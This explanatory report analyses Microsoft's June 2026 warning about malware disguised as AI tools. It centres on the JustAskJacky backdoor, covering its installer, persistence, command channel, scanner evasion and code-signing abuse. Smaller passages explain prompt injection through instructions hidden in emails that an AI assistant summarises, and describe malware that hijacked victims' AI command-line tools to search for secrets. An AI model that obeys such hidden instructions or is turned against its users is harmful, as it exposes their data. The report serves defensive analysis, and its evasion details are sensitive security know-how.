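# Microsoft's June 2026 Warning That AI Adoption Gives Attackers New Openings

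## What Microsoft's incident responders said in June 2026

On 3 June 2026, two Microsoft security researchers told an audience at Infosecurity Europe, a trade event in London, that the spread of artificial intelligence inside organizations gives attackers new ways to break in. Mary Asaolu, a senior security researcher, and Meaghan Bradshaw, a principal security researcher, spoke for Microsoft's Detection and Response Team (DART), which investigates intrusions at customers' organizations. Their talk was titled "Securing AI in the Age of Intelligent Threats". The only public account of it appears to be Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Creates New Opportunities for Attackers to Distribute Malware, Microsoft Warns*, published the next day.

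Their main case was JustAskJacky, an AI assistant that employees download to help with everyday work. It also gives criminals a hidden way into the computer. DART found it at a customer's organization while investigating something else. Bradshaw also warned about flaws in AI-written code, and Asaolu warned about attackers manipulating useful AI.

### How an installed program lets an attacker in

An example without AI can explain the mechanism. Someone in an accounts department needs to merge PDF files, searches the web for a free tool and installs one that looks decent. The tool merges PDFs, but it also does something its publisher didn't mention. That makes it a trojan, a program that does something useful, or appears to, and hides a malicious function. A trojan that does its advertised job well is harder to catch than one that fails, because the employee has no reason to complain and keeps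 using it.

The hidden function here is a backdoor, code that lets an attacker run commands on the computer remotely. Company firewalls block most connections that start from outside, so the attacker usually can't reach an office computer directly. Instead, the backdoor starts the connection from inside. It contacts a machine that the attacker runs, known as a command-and-control server, sends details of the computer it is on and fetches instructions. On a network monitor, this traffic can look much like a browser loading a web page. The server may send no instructions for weeks, then send one to list the user's files or to download another program that steals passwords or encrypts files for ransom.

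The installer also sets up persistence, a change to the computer that makes malware run again after a restart or at set times, so shutting down the computer doesn't end the attack. On Windows this is often a scheduled task, an entry in the same list that legitimate software uses for its update checks. JustAskJacky's task ran every four hours. Deleting the visible program, the PDF tool, may not be enough, because the scheduled task and the backdoor it launches stay on the computer. When Microsoft describes how its responders evict an attacker, it lists accounts, backdoors and command-and-control channels as separate things to deal with.

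Real cases follow the same pattern. *Unpacking the SoftwareOK attack chain* (Jomadkar, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes tampered installers for two Windows utilities, Q-Dir and DesktopOK, that put Python-based backdoors on computers and gave attackers persistent remote access. Neither utility is an AI product. Microsoft published the analysis in December 2026, six months after the London talk, so attackers had not come to depend on AI as bait.

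### Which intrusions DART sees

Microsoft has sold incident response since 2008. In *Meet DART, the people behind Microsoft Incident Response*, Zophar (2025) reported that the team, DART, handled more than 4,500 engagements in 2024, but did not separate emergencies from preventive work. DART's staff include forensic analysts, infrastructure specialists and threat hunters, who search networks for intruders.

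Under Microsoft's Unified support contracts, general support staff take the first call from a customer that suspects a break-in. According to Microsoft, they check that the incident is real and try to contain it, and the specialist response team takes over when the incident goes beyond that. Microsoft charges for the service by the hour. According to its sales document *Cybersecurity Incident Response*, customers can buy the service during a crisis or in advance, and those who pay for a retainer get a response within two hours. The responders then work out how far the attacker has got, contain the damage and restore the customer's control over its systems.

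Responders are well placed to learn how a serious intrusion works, because they can collect logs and malware from the affected computers and question the product engineers who built the systems. But their cases are a poor guide to how often attacks happen, since they don't see minor incidents that the support desk resolves, attacks that antivirus software blocks, or intrusions that nobody has noticed.

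Price also affects which cases Microsoft's incident responders handle. Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) cautioned readers of Microsoft's incident-response statistics that only large organizations can afford to hire the team after a breach. Microsoft says it has helped customers of all sizes, though its examples are the government of Albania, a large financial services company and a healthcare organization.

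Microsoft reported that attackers had collected data in nearly 80% of its incident-response engagements over a year. The figure covers only cases that customers brought to the team, so it doesn't show what share of all organizations lose data. Estimating that would also require knowing how many organizations had a smaller incident or none. Motives also vary by sector. Espionage was the motive in only 4% of the engagements that Virtualization Review discussed, but the article advised readers to expect a much higher share at a defense contractor and close to zero in retail.

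DART found JustAskJacky by accident; the customer had not called about it. That makes the case more interesting as evidence, because responders who find whatever else is on an organization's computers are doing something closer to a spot check. If DART had counted how many of its engagements turned up a fake AI tool, the count would roughly measure how common such tools are, at least among organizations that already had some other security problem. A count from its compromise assessments, in which the team searches a customer's network before any emergency, would be better still. Infosecurity Magazine reported neither count.

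The magazine took the accidental discovery as a sign of how well the assistant avoided detection. That inference is fair for that one customer, but it doesn't show how many other organizations' defenses had caught the same program, because those organizations would have had no reason to call incident responders.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Bradshaw's central claim was that employees install malicious software posing as AI tools, and that attackers know employees are looking for such tools. One well-examined case is enough to show that this happens, but not that it happens often, and nothing in the published account suggests that she gave a rate.

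"Nearly half of AI code contains flaws," she said, adding that attackers can exploit the flaws to compromise applications or data. Attackers don't have to trick an employee in this case, because the organization builds the weakness into its own software. That figure depends on which AI systems wrote the code, for what tasks, and what the testers counted as a flaw, and the press account gives no source for it. To exploit a flaw, an attacker also has to find it, reach it and gain something valuable from it.

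She also argued that excitement about AI leads to "users putting their guard down and not knowing what they are running". Most people who have watched colleagues try new AI tools will find this believable, but testing it would require measuring whether the same people install an unknown AI assistant more readily than an unknown PDF tool.

A DART case that began with a customer's call in November 2025 shows that attackers can succeed without exploiting enthusiasm for AI. Microsoft said the attacker contacted employees over Microsoft Teams, the company's chat and calling program, and posed as IT support. After two failed attempts, an employee trusted the supposed IT support and granted remote access through Quick Assist, a legitimate Windows support tool. The attacker used that access to bring in malware, some of it inside a disguised installer. Eagerness for AI may well lead more people to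 let their guard down, but how many more is unknown.

Asaolu made the remaining claim, that "the same AI that's useful can be easily manipulated by threat actors". She said the team had seen this in its daily investigations and in social engineering (deceiving people to get access or information). This claim is the hardest of the four to assess because it can mean two different things.

### Whose AI is it?

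Asaolu may have meant that attackers use AI themselves, for instance to draft a convincing email to an employee or imitate a manager's voice. The mention of social engineering suggests this meaning. Or she may have meant that attackers turn a victim's own AI against the victim, which fits the word "manipulated" better. One way to do this is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that an AI system reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in an email that a company's AI assistant will read when it summarizes an inbox.

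Neither the published quotation nor DART's other publications settle the matter. Microsoft lists a post on hidden instructions among its incident-response articles, but the post describes a scenario rather than reporting an attack on a customer.

The phrase "AI adoption" has the same double meaning. It refers to victims adopting AI in the magazine's headline, and to attackers adopting it in Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), an October analysis of how North Korean attackers use AI across their operations. Both problems are real, but they call for different responses. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the attack would still work on an organization that used no AI. A phishing email written by a chatbot would still work, so giving up AI would not protect anyone from it. A hidden instruction meant for an AI assistant would do nothing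 without an assistant to read it, and attackers can exploit flaws in AI-written code only at organizations that run such code.

JustAskJacky also belongs on the victims' side, because its bait works on people who want an AI assistant. But an attacker could target an organization with no interest in AI by offering a different program with much the same backdoor, as the attackers behind the tampered utilities did. In this kind of attack, AI adoption mainly affects which program attackers use as bait, and has far less effect on how they break in.

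In a few attacks, the attackers use AI tools that their victims had already installed. In a November summary of its annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) described malware known as "s1ngularity", which hijacked AI command-line tools on victims' computers and used them to search for passwords, keys and other secrets. The 225 victims lost a total of roughly 20,000 files and 2,000 secrets. The AI-driven search would have failed on a computer without those tools.

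Microsoft's written work generally separates AI as a tool for attackers from AI as an attack surface, meaning a set of places where an attacker can try to get in. *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (Microsoft, 2026), published two months before the talk, makes the distinction in its title. Microsoft's full Digital Defense Report (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, has one chapter on AI as the new attack surface and another on the wider AI threat landscape. The Microsoft summary is fairly restrained about attackers' own use of AI. It records the first documented automated ransomware extortion attack in early July 2026, a month after the London talk, and adds that the volume of AI-orchestrated activity remains low and that people still direct most complex intrusions.

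Coverage of the conference was less careful. Attackers' use of AI was the big theme of the keynotes, according to Computer Weekly's *AI turbo-charging cyber crime and response* (2026). Stuart McKenzie of Mandiant Consulting, Google's incident-response business, said there that attackers had begun building language models into their attacks in mid-2025. Coverage seems to have treated Asaolu and Bradshaw's talk as part of that theme. Infosecurity Magazine introduced their advice as a response to "AI-powered cyber threats", which is an odd description of a trojan whose AI is there to attract users. Infosecurity Europe's (2026) roundup of the event listed the talk under the heading "Threat actors using AI", but its one-sentence summary covers malware disguised as AI tools and vulnerable AI-generated code, neither of which requires the attacker to use AI.

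### The public record of the talk

That roundup draws on the magazine's coverage, so it is not an independent source. No slides, recording or Microsoft write-up of the talk appears to be public, and the list of incident-response articles that Microsoft had online in September 2026 included nothing on the talk or on JustAskJacky. Outsiders therefore know about the session only from one short news article. It quotes both speakers and outlines the malware, but it gives no case count or dataset and identifies no victims, even by industry. Asaolu and Bradshaw may well have presented more at the session.

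Microsoft disclosed more about the Teams case than about the JustAskJacky case. For the Teams case, it gave the month of the customer's call, the number of failed attempts, the tool the attacker used to get in, and the order in which the malware arrived. It also reported that the intrusion was short and limited, that the attacker did not reach its objectives, and that the responders found no persistence. No equivalent details are public for the customer with JustAskJacky, including how long the program had been there and whether anyone had used the backdoor.

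Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells incident response, security software and an AI assistant, Copilot, and a warning about unfamiliar AI tools favors a company whose tools are well known. That makes evidence from other sources useful, and it exists for JustAskJacky. Red Canary, a security company, did its own analysis of the malware and also found a working AI tool with a hidden means of remote control. It listed JustAskJacky among several trojans that had made headlines in June and July 2025, about a year before Bradshaw described it in London. Red Canary had seen the attackers do little after installation beyond running a few reconnaissance commands, probably to choose which victims were worth pursuing.

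## How the JustAskJacky assistant hides a backdoor

JustAskJacky's website offered a free Windows program in which a cartoon woman named Jacky answers everyday questions. The antivirus company G DATA, which wrote about the program in August 2025, gave the example of asking how to repair a bathroom doorknob. The site looked professional, with privacy and terms tabs and no spelling mistakes. The assistant worked, but its installer also added a second program that users never saw.

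Several analysts took the installer apart, and their published data show that it was the same program. A file's hash is a short string computed from its contents, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. The hash that G DATA published matches one in Alert Overload's *Node Malware / EvilAI* (2025), a security analyst's notes. Those notes also record the hidden script and the server it contacts. The same server address appears in *JustAskJacky*, the security company Red Canary's profile of the malware. Some of the finer details come from closely related programs.

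### The installer and the chatbot

The download is an installer built with Inno Setup, a free tool that many ordinary Windows programs use. It carries a code-signing certificate, a digital credential that ties a program to a named publisher. The signature makes the installer look legitimate but also gives investigators a company name to search for. The installer tends to stay in the Downloads folder under the assistant's name.

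JustAskJacky contains the visible assistant, a copy of the program Node.js, a script for it to run, and a settings file for a scheduled task.

The JustAskJacky assistant is more or less a website shown in a program's window. According to Alert Overload, the programs in this family use WebView2, a Microsoft component for displaying web pages inside a program, and the pages look like the work of an AI coding tool. The assistant gets its answers over the internet, and G DATA reported that the server that supplies them also sends the hidden commands. None of these analysts identified the AI model behind the answers.

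If G DATA is right about the shared server, the attacker also receives users' questions. An employee who pasted a contract or a customer list into Jacky would have given it to the attacker even without a backdoor, and this would look like normal use of the assistant on a network monitor. No analyst has reported that the operators collect what users type. However, Nahorney and Walton (2025) found in *Expel Quarterly Threat Report, Q3 2025* that a separate fake PDF editor uploaded every file a user modified to its makers' server.

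### The hidden script

Node.js runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, outside a browser. Software developers use it all the time, but someone in an accounts department probably doesn't have it, so the installer puts a copy in a folder in the user's profile, where programs can usually install without an administrator's password.

In June 2026, blueteamcoolteam's *The Node.js loader that locks its own strings to the folder* examined what looks like a later version of the same malware. It found that the copy of Node.js was genuine and carried its real publisher's signature, so security software has good reason to trust the program that runs the malicious script. The script was the only malicious file on the disk. Still, a private copy of a developer's tool is unusual on the computer of someone who doesn't write software.

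The script's file name is a long string of letters and digits in the format Windows uses for identifiers. Its code is obfuscated, meaning that a tool has rewritten it so that it still runs but is very hard for people to read. Red Canary traced the obfuscation to Obfuscator.io, a public website that obfuscates JavaScript. Public tools can also reverse it. Security5magics' *EvilAI*, a blog analysis of a different JustAskJacky sample, used one successfully after stepping through the code had revealed little.

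Infosecurity Magazine reported from the London talk that the backdoor was "written in Java", but Red Canary, Alert Overload and security5magics all found JavaScript. The two are different languages, and Node.js doesn't run Java. It is much more likely that a speaker or the reporter made a slip than that DART found a different build.

The assistant doesn't need the script to work. In security5magics' *EvilAI* post on a fake internet speed test that hides the same kind of backdoor, the analyst deleted the script and the speed test ran as before. G DATA had presented JustAskJacky as a trojan in the strict sense, in which the useful and malicious parts are inseparable. The speed-test result suggests instead that they are a separate decoy and backdoor that share an installer.

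That arrangement lets the operators put a new decoy on the same backdoor whenever an old one becomes well known. Red Canary has tracked more than a dozen names. Only four of the eleven file names in its profile belong to AI helpers: Jacky, Betty, Bobby and Gilbert. Five belong to programs that offer product manuals, one to a sudoku game and one to a program that supposedly fixes PDFs.

### The scheduled task

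The installer loads the settings file into Windows' task scheduler, which then uses Node.js to run the script at set times, so the malware persists. This also leaves an entry in the computer's task list. In Red Canary's example, the entry has the same random-looking name as the script.

Accounts differ on how often the task runs. Two more analyses give a schedule. *EvilAI Operators Use AI-Generated Code and Fake Apps for Far-Reaching Attacks*, a 2025 report from the security company Trend Micro, covers a group of programs that includes JustAskJacky. Alert Overload's *EvilAI Update* covers a variant from February 2026.

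| Account | Program | Reported schedule |
|---|---|---|
| G DATA, August 2025 | JustAskJacky | Random times, several times a day |
| Trend Micro, 2025 | Programs grouped as "EvilAI" | Daily at 10:51, repeating every 4 hours |
| security5magics, September 2025 | Fake speed test and similar programs | About every 12 hours |
| Alert Overload, February 2026 | Fake manual finder | Every 24 hours, with a random delay of up to 30 minutes |
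| Infosecurity Magazine, June 2026 | JustAskJacky, as presented at the talk | Every 4 hours |

Most of the conflict is only apparent, because each installer includes its own settings file with the schedule in it, so the operators can change the interval with every release. In the February 2026 file, the interval is fixed but can look random because Windows adds a different delay to each start. A shorter interval with a similar delay would fit what G DATA saw, though that is a guess about the original program.

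The four-hour figure is the least reliable one for JustAskJacky. Trend Micro's four-hour task has a name that imitates a Windows health check, and it runs a script from a temporary folder. Red Canary's example is named after its script, which it runs from the decoy program's folder. The other traces in that part of Trend Micro's report (a shortcut, a startup entry and a second scheduled task) come from a program called PDF Editor. Hahn and Sorita (2025) found the same second task when they analyzed PDF Editor for G DATA. The four-hour figure therefore probably applies to PDF Editor or something close to it.

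DART may still have seen a four-hour task on its customer's computer, but the figure could also have come into the talk or the article from Trend Micro's report. The article and the report both refer to "professional-looking interfaces and valid digital signatures" and say, in nearly the same words, that these make the software hard for users and security tools to tell from the real thing. Whichever borrowed from the other, the two accounts don't count as independent confirmation of the four-hour interval.

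### The check-in and the reply

Once the task starts it, the script reads the computer's Windows version and machine identifier, a long code that normally stays the same until someone reinstalls Windows. It sends both to the command-and-control server. security5magics captured and decoded one of these messages from JustAskJacky. It was labeled a "heartbeat", a routine check-in, and also contained a session number, the malware's version number (0.0.2) and an empty field for further data, but no passwords or documents. The attacker can use this information to count installations, recognize a computer that checks in again and choose which ones to focus on.

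The script scrambles the message before sending it. It generates a 16-byte key and combines it with the message using XOR, an operation that undoes itself when repeated with the same key. It then puts the key at the front, converts everything to ordinary text characters and sends it. The scrambling hides the contents from filters that look for telltale words, but it won't stop an analyst for long, because the key travels with the message and anyone who captures the message and knows the scheme can read it.

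A network log will show the computer repeatedly contacting the same strange address. JustAskJacky's address begins with "api" and 18 random-looking letters and digits. Five of the six programs in Alert Overload's 2025 notes use addresses of this form.

The server's reply uses the same encoding and can contain more JavaScript. The script decodes it and passes it to a standard function that runs text as code. The new code exists only in the memory of the running Node.js program, not in a file. This makes the small script a full backdoor, because the attacker can choose what to run on each computer after installation. The code can generally do whatever the employee's account can.

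To demonstrate this, security5magics redirected the fake speed test to a server on the analyst's own machine. The server replied with a harmless script that opened a message box. The experiment shows that the backdoor can run a script sent by a server, but it doesn't show what the real operators send.

This step also leaves the least evidence. blueteamcoolteam examined the June 2026 version and concluded that investigators could recover what the operators had sent only from the computer's memory or logs. Windows may have logged any programs the code launched, if the organization had turned on that kind of logging. That version of the script also saved its text output to a file in its working folder, which could help an investigator who reaches the file in time.

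### What the operators have sent

Analysts who have contacted the real servers have mostly received nothing. On 22 September 2025, the speed test's server returned an empty list of tasks to security5magics. In June 2026, blueteamcoolteam received the same empty list, even after supplying the machine identifier of a real victim.

In the February 2026 variant, the server checks a computer's identifier before sending the next stage. Alert Overload got a blank response when it sent a made-up identifier, but got a download address and instructions when it sent one from a computer that had run the installer. This check can hide much of the operation from researchers, so an empty reply to a researcher is weak evidence that victims get nothing. Testing with a real victim's identifier avoids that problem, but the test covers only one computer, after the incident.

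Red Canary found that little beyond reconnaissance follows installation. This is better evidence because it comes from monitoring customers' computers over many months. It also has a limit, because such customers tend to remove malware once they hear about it, possibly before the operators start the next stage.

There are two weak hints about motive. Red Canary's *Intelligence Insights* (2025), a monthly bulletin, reported that one sample had text related to cryptomining in its memory, and suggested that the server might have been sending mining code. Cryptomining uses a computer's processor to earn cryptocurrency. The February 2026 installer also reports each installation to its makers, along with a number labeled "affid". That looks like an affiliate ID, which software distributors use to credit whoever brought in a customer. If so, somebody may be earning a fee per victim. Red Canary's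 profile still describes the malware as having "mysterious goals".

Infosecurity Magazine wrote that criminals use the backdoor to deliver malware. This is plausible given how the backdoor works, but the article doesn't identify any malware delivered this way.

### Is JustAskJacky part of "EvilAI"?

The most alarming behavior linked to JustAskJacky is the theft of browser data, but the link exists only because Trend Micro uses the name "EvilAI" for a group of programs that includes JustAskJacky, PDF Editor, One Start, Recipe Lister and Tampered Chef. While investigating this group, Trend Micro saw an attacker check whether Chrome or Edge was running, search for antivirus products, force the browsers to close and copy files from their user profiles. Someone who finds JustAskJacky on a laptop could easily conclude from Trend Micro's report that the laptop's browser data has been stolen.

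Red Canary treats JustAskJacky and Tampered Chef as distinct threats because it found no shared JavaScript files or signers. Its *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026) lists each as a newcomer to its top ten for 2025. They also receive commands differently. The original Tampered Chef, a recipe program, read its instructions from invisible characters in the recipes it downloaded.

PDF Editor appears to belong to a third family. *The history of AppSuite* (Walton, 2025), a study for the security company Expel, attributed PDF Editor, ManualFinder and OneStart to one team, whose malware is called BaoLoader. The team had used at least 26 code-signing certificates over seven years, many of them for companies in Panama and Malaysia, while the recipe program's certificates belonged to companies in Ukraine and Great Britain. According to Walton, "TamperedChef" began as a joke name for the recipe program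 and was accidentally applied to PDF Editor after a tweet.

Trend Micro's own list of signers supports the separation. It names six companies:

- App Interplace and Pixel Catalyst Media also appear in Red Canary's list of revoked JustAskJacky certificates.
- Glint Software and Echo Infini are BaoLoader signers in Walton's study.
- Global Tech Allies signed the recipe program, according to the same study.
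- Byte Media appears in neither list.

None of the five identifiable companies signed code for more than one malware family. Trend Micro links the families largely by their shared methods, such as working decoys, valid signatures and code that seems to come from an AI model. These similarities are weak evidence of a common author, since criminals copy each other and the tools are easy to get.

Separate code and certificates don't prove that separate people are responsible, because one operator could run two codebases and buy certificates under many company names. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, avoids this problem by using "TamperedChef-style" to describe a type of malware without attributing it to a single author or group. The name "EvilAI" has become ambiguous. Alert Overload uses it more narrowly, for programs that share JustAskJacky's installer design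 and hidden Node.js script, so two articles about EvilAI may describe different malware.

Trend Micro's report lists the copying of browser data alongside PDF Editor's shortcut and startup entry, so PDF Editor is the program most likely to have copied it. Sophos' *TamperedChef serves bad ads with infostealers as the main course* also describes attackers remotely activating hidden functions that collected browser credentials and cookies, in software that Sophos calls TamperedChef. At Expel, however, Nahorney and Walton had not seen BaoLoader's operators steal credentials, and mostly saw them install other software to collect commissions. The two companies disagree, or at least their customers had different experiences, but the disagreement is not about JustAskJacky.

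An organization that finds Jacky on a laptop therefore has no good reason to announce that browser data was stolen. It can't rule out theft either, because the server could have sent code to steal the data, and that code would have left little trace on the disk.

### From the first samples to the London talk and after

Red Canary found related samples from December 2024 under other names. One certificate on its list of revoked certificates dates from July 2024, so preparations may have started by then. JustAskJacky itself appeared around mid-2025.

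It then spread fast enough to top Red Canary's monthly list of the most widespread threats in October 2025. Red Canary's *Intelligence Insights* (2026) for January still ranked it first for December, but with a fifth of October's volume. A February briefing by Red Canary (2026) on January's threats noted that it had disappeared.

The operators were still active on 2 February 2026, when Alert Overload observed an incident that began with a user clicking on a Google ad for a program that finds instruction manuals. This version added a stage. The first installer opened a working manual finder and reported the computer's machine identifier to the operators. The manual finder then requested permission from a server to continue, and only after a valid answer did it download a second installer containing Node.js, the script and the task. The first download didn't contain the backdoor, so anyone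 who examined only that file would have missed it. The new task was called "Application Maintenance", which is less conspicuous than a string of random characters.

The malware returned to Red Canary's top ten in March but had dropped out again by the time Bradshaw presented it in London on 3 June.

Infosecurity Magazine didn't report when DART came across its copy by chance. If it was in early 2025, DART found the program before almost anyone else. By autumn 2025, the program's name, hash and server address were public, and a customer's security staff could have searched for them.

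The article also doesn't explain how the program was discovered. Responders on a large case often collect lists of installed software, scheduled tasks and network connections from many computers, and JustAskJacky would appear in all three. An employee using the assistant wouldn't see these traces. Bradshaw advised customers to review nonstandard applications and remove those with no business need, which would fit a discovery made from a software list, but that is speculation.

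About a week after the talk, blueteamcoolteam documented the version whose genuine copy of Node.js is described above. Its author didn't mention JustAskJacky and saw a possible relative in Tsundere, another network of infected computers that uses Node.js. The script more closely resembles the one in the 2025 speed test. Both send the same kinds of information about the computer, give their version as 0.2.1 and receive the same empty task list. The newer script adds a defense against analysts by encrypting its internal text with the name of the folder that contains it. An analyst who copies the file to another folder gets errors until they work out the key.

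In July 2026, the month after the talk, JustAskJacky returned to Red Canary's top ten, tied for fourth. It was now posing mostly as a PDF reader, according to Red Canary's *Intelligence Insights* (2026) for August.

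## Why scanners and signatures did not expose the fake tools

G DATA reported in August 2025 that the scanners on VirusTotal had found nothing wrong with JustAskJacky. VirusTotal is a website that runs an uploaded file through many companies' antivirus scanners and shows which ones flag it. Careful users check new downloads there before opening them. The scanners had also passed a recipe program and an image-search tool that hid backdoors. JustAskJacky's installer also had a code-signing certificate, so an employee who checked both the scan results and the signature would have had two reasons to trust it.

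### How new code gets past a scanner

Static scanning means checking a file's contents for known malicious patterns without running it. The simplest method compares the file's hash with a list of hashes from known malware. This rarely causes a false alarm, but changing a single byte produces a different hash. A more flexible method looks for a distinctive stretch of code that analysts found in earlier malware, so it can catch an altered copy. Both methods require someone to have already seen the malware or something like it.

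Attackers have mostly relied on packing to reuse old malware. A packer compresses or encrypts the malicious program and wraps it in a small program that unpacks it in memory. The file looks new, but the old code still runs, so a full antivirus product may recognize it by scanning the computer's memory. Newly written code doesn't have this weakness, because nobody has a pattern for it yet, in the file or in memory.

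JustAskJacky contains even less for a static scanner to find, because its hidden script only fetches instructions, and anything more harmful arrives later. Many legitimate programs also contact a server and run what it sends, for example to install updates. Unit 42 similarly says that static analysis sometimes can't tell malware from adware, which makes money by showing advertisements, and that the difference becomes clear only after somebody misuses the program.

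Attackers can keep their files looking new without AI. Unit 42 found that the makers of similar trojans rebuilt their programs with minor changes, typically at intervals of a week to a month, to defeat hash matching and other static checks.

An antivirus company's full product may block a file that its scanner on VirusTotal passes. According to G DATA, the scanners on the site rely mostly on static scanning and leave out the companies' tools for analyzing behavior, context and memory. G DATA gave JustAskJacky's scheduled task as an example of something a full product would flag as suspicious.

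Attackers still test their malware on VirusTotal, or on underground copies of it, because it is the easiest test to run. They can keep changing a file until the scanners no longer flag it, so a clean result may be partly due to this testing. G DATA didn't report how often full products, including its own, blocked these programs while VirusTotal showed them as clean.

### G DATA's explanation for the return of trojans

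G DATA's argument is mainly about effort. It said that for the previous 10 to 15 years, few criminals built malware into a useful program of their own, because writing the program and a website good enough to promote it was too much work. They usually used a ready-made tool, called a joiner or binder, to attach ordinary malware to somebody else's program.

Language models make both a new program and a convincing website easier to produce. G DATA gives the example of a recipe program whose website needs a whole database of recipes and food pictures, which a criminal could not feasibly have produced before. The new program also passes static scanners without packing. The website helps gain people's trust, since they tend to distrust sites that look hastily made or contain spelling mistakes, and a language model can easily fix both problems.

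The main evidence is TamperedChef, the recipe program that took commands from invisible characters in its recipes. Its makers had not packed it, and it went undetected on VirusTotal for six weeks after its first submission. Walton lists a file with the same hash and dates its first submission to 6 May 2025, so the six weeks ran until mid-June. One of the analyses that G DATA links to is dated 6 June, so at least one person had apparently written publicly about the program while the scanners still failed to detect it.

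TamperedChef's code was also tidy and full of comments, which are notes explaining what code does. Some correctly described where the program decoded and ran its hidden commands. Criminals who write malware by hand have little reason to label the backdoor for investigators, whereas language models often add comments by default. G DATA called this a strong indicator that a model had written the code, but said it did not know for sure.

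The six weeks have other possible explanations. A scan of the program file would not find commands that arrived later in recipes. The file was also signed, and Microsoft has reported that signed malware tends to have lower detection rates early on. The new code, hidden commands and signature may all have helped the file avoid detection, but it isn't possible to tell from a single file how much each contributed.

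It is also unclear how far the explanation applies to JustAskJacky. Trend Micro stated as fact that the tool's makers had used AI to produce legitimate-looking code. But they had obfuscated the hidden script, and obfuscation normally removes the kind of comments that G DATA relied on in TamperedChef.

The evidence of AI use is stronger for the websites. Unit 42 compared download pages from different campaigns and found that they looked alike but their code was structured differently. Someone copying a template would normally keep its structure, while a language model asked for a similar page several times would produce a different structure each time. Unit 42 was less sure about the programs. One group's code varied so much between campaigns that Unit 42 suspected either several development teams or generative AI.

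Walton traces the team behind PDF Editor back to 2018, before language models could write a working application. This weakens G DATA's argument less than it seems to, because in many of the earlier cases the team's installers had names such as "WinRarSetup" and "MinecraftSetup" but all installed the same existing program, Web Companion. The team's PDF tools appear in Walton's samples from early 2024, when chatbots that write code were already widely available. This timing fits with AI having made an existing business cheaper to run, but doesn't prove it.

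### What a valid signature proves

Code signing is supposed to help with programs that nobody has seen before by identifying who made them. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, a study by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues for a 2026 security conference, outlines how it works. The publisher computes the file's hash and encrypts the hash with a private key that nobody else should have. The publisher attaches the result, called the signature, to the file along with a certificate containing the publisher's name and a matching public key. Windows uses the public key to decrypt the signature, computes the file's hash again and compares the two hashes. If they match, the file has not changed since somebody with the private key signed it.

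The name is only as reliable as the certificate authority, a company that Microsoft trusts to check publishers' identities. The *Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) from the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body, require an authority to confirm a company's legal identity and address, and that the person applying may act for it. If the company is less than three years old, the authority must also check that person's identity. An extended validation (EV) certificate requires stricter checks, including evidence that the company has a physical place of business and is operating.

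None of these checks covers the software. Under the rules, a certificate identifies the publisher, not a particular program. An authority can therefore follow every rule and still issue a certificate to a properly registered company whose only product is malware.

Criminals usually impersonate a real business, according to Walton. They may set up a web domain that resembles the company's, or get their own contact details into a government database of companies. The PDF Editor team instead registered its own companies. Unit 42 found another group that seemed to get new certificates by renaming companies it already owned.

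Attackers can also steal code-signing certificates. The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that researchers had linked an April breach at DigiCert, a certificate authority, to part of a Chinese cybercrime group that stole such certificates.

A large operation can afford certificates. Unit 42 estimated that one group had spent more than $10,000 on 34 of them, and thought the group would consider that a reasonable business expense.

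### The companies that signed JustAskJacky

Red Canary lists five certificates that JustAskJacky's operators used and the issuer later revoked before they expired. All five were EV certificates from Sectigo, a large certificate authority, so each company had passed the stricter checks that EV certificates require.

| Company | Valid from | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| DataX Engine LLC | 19 July 2024 | 19 July 2025 |
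| Pixel Catalyst Media LLC | 17 January 2025 | 17 January 2028 |
| App Interplace LLC | 22 January 2025 | 22 January 2028 |
| Fusion Core Reach LLC | 14 March 2025 | 14 March 2026 |
| Method Marketing Media LLC | 25 June 2025 | 25 June 2026 |

Red Canary suggests checking whether the signer's name suits the program and whether it is too vague. A marketing company is an odd publisher for a household-advice chatbot, and "Fusion Core Reach" could be the name of almost any business. These signs justify a closer look but not much more, since many honest software companies have equally vague names.

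Most of the certificates were also new. When JustAskJacky appeared around the middle of 2025, four of the five were about six months old or less. Trend Micro found that App Interplace and Pixel Catalyst Media were themselves registered only in 2024 or 2025. Established companies, by contrast, often have certificates going back years under the same name.

The age of a single certificate will become a less useful clue. Since March 2026, the CA/Browser Forum has limited new certificates to 460 days, so even a publisher with a 20-year history will have a fairly recent one. Investigators can still check when the company was registered and whether it has held earlier certificates.

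Red Canary also checks what else the signer has signed. A certificate that appears on unrelated programs is suspicious, and so are programs that share a name but have several unrelated signers. JustAskJacky looks suspicious by this test because its malware family has more than a dozen program names and at least five signers. Expert Insights' *Windows Users at Risk From Obfuscated JavaScript Malware, Acronis Warns* reported that the security company Acronis had found a wider set of malicious programs that imitated legitimate applications and worked in the same way. Acronis named DataX Engine as one of the newly formed shell companies that had signed them.

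This is probably the most informative of Red Canary's questions, but an employee installing one program sees only one company name. To find the other files, the employee would need a malware database and some time. Even then, Red Canary cautions that the answers probably won't confirm malicious intent.

### Why revocation doesn't solve the problem

A certificate authority that learns of abuse can revoke the certificate, which adds it to a public list that Windows checks. But someone has to recognize and report the malware first, so revocation comes too late for the earliest victims, and it doesn't remove the malware from their computers. Revoking the certificate on JustAskJacky's installer, for example, doesn't stop the hidden script, which is a separate file.

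Old copies of the installer may also still pass the signature check. Signatures usually include a timestamp, and Windows can still accept files signed before the certificate's revocation date. If the certificate authority sets that date too late, malware signed before it still looks valid. Zhao and colleagues judged 23.78% of revocation dates inaccurate and counted 91,346 malicious files that could still pass the check.

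Only 17.56% of the abused certificates in their study had been revoked. They identified 43,286 such certificates, linked to 46 authorities, from about 3.2 million signed malicious files. The total includes invalid and untrusted certificates, so the rate could be different for those that Windows would accept. At least 39% of the unrevoked certificates could not be revoked because of flaws in the system's design. Their data on trends stop in 2023, so authorities may have improved since.

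Attackers can also replace revoked certificates. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which Sectigo revoked two certificates, and the attackers got 16 more from it by slightly changing the applicant company's details. Attackers can apply to other certificate authorities too. Walton found that Eclipse Media, one of the PDF Editor team's companies, had obtained certificates from four authorities.

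### Fox Tempest's signing service for criminals

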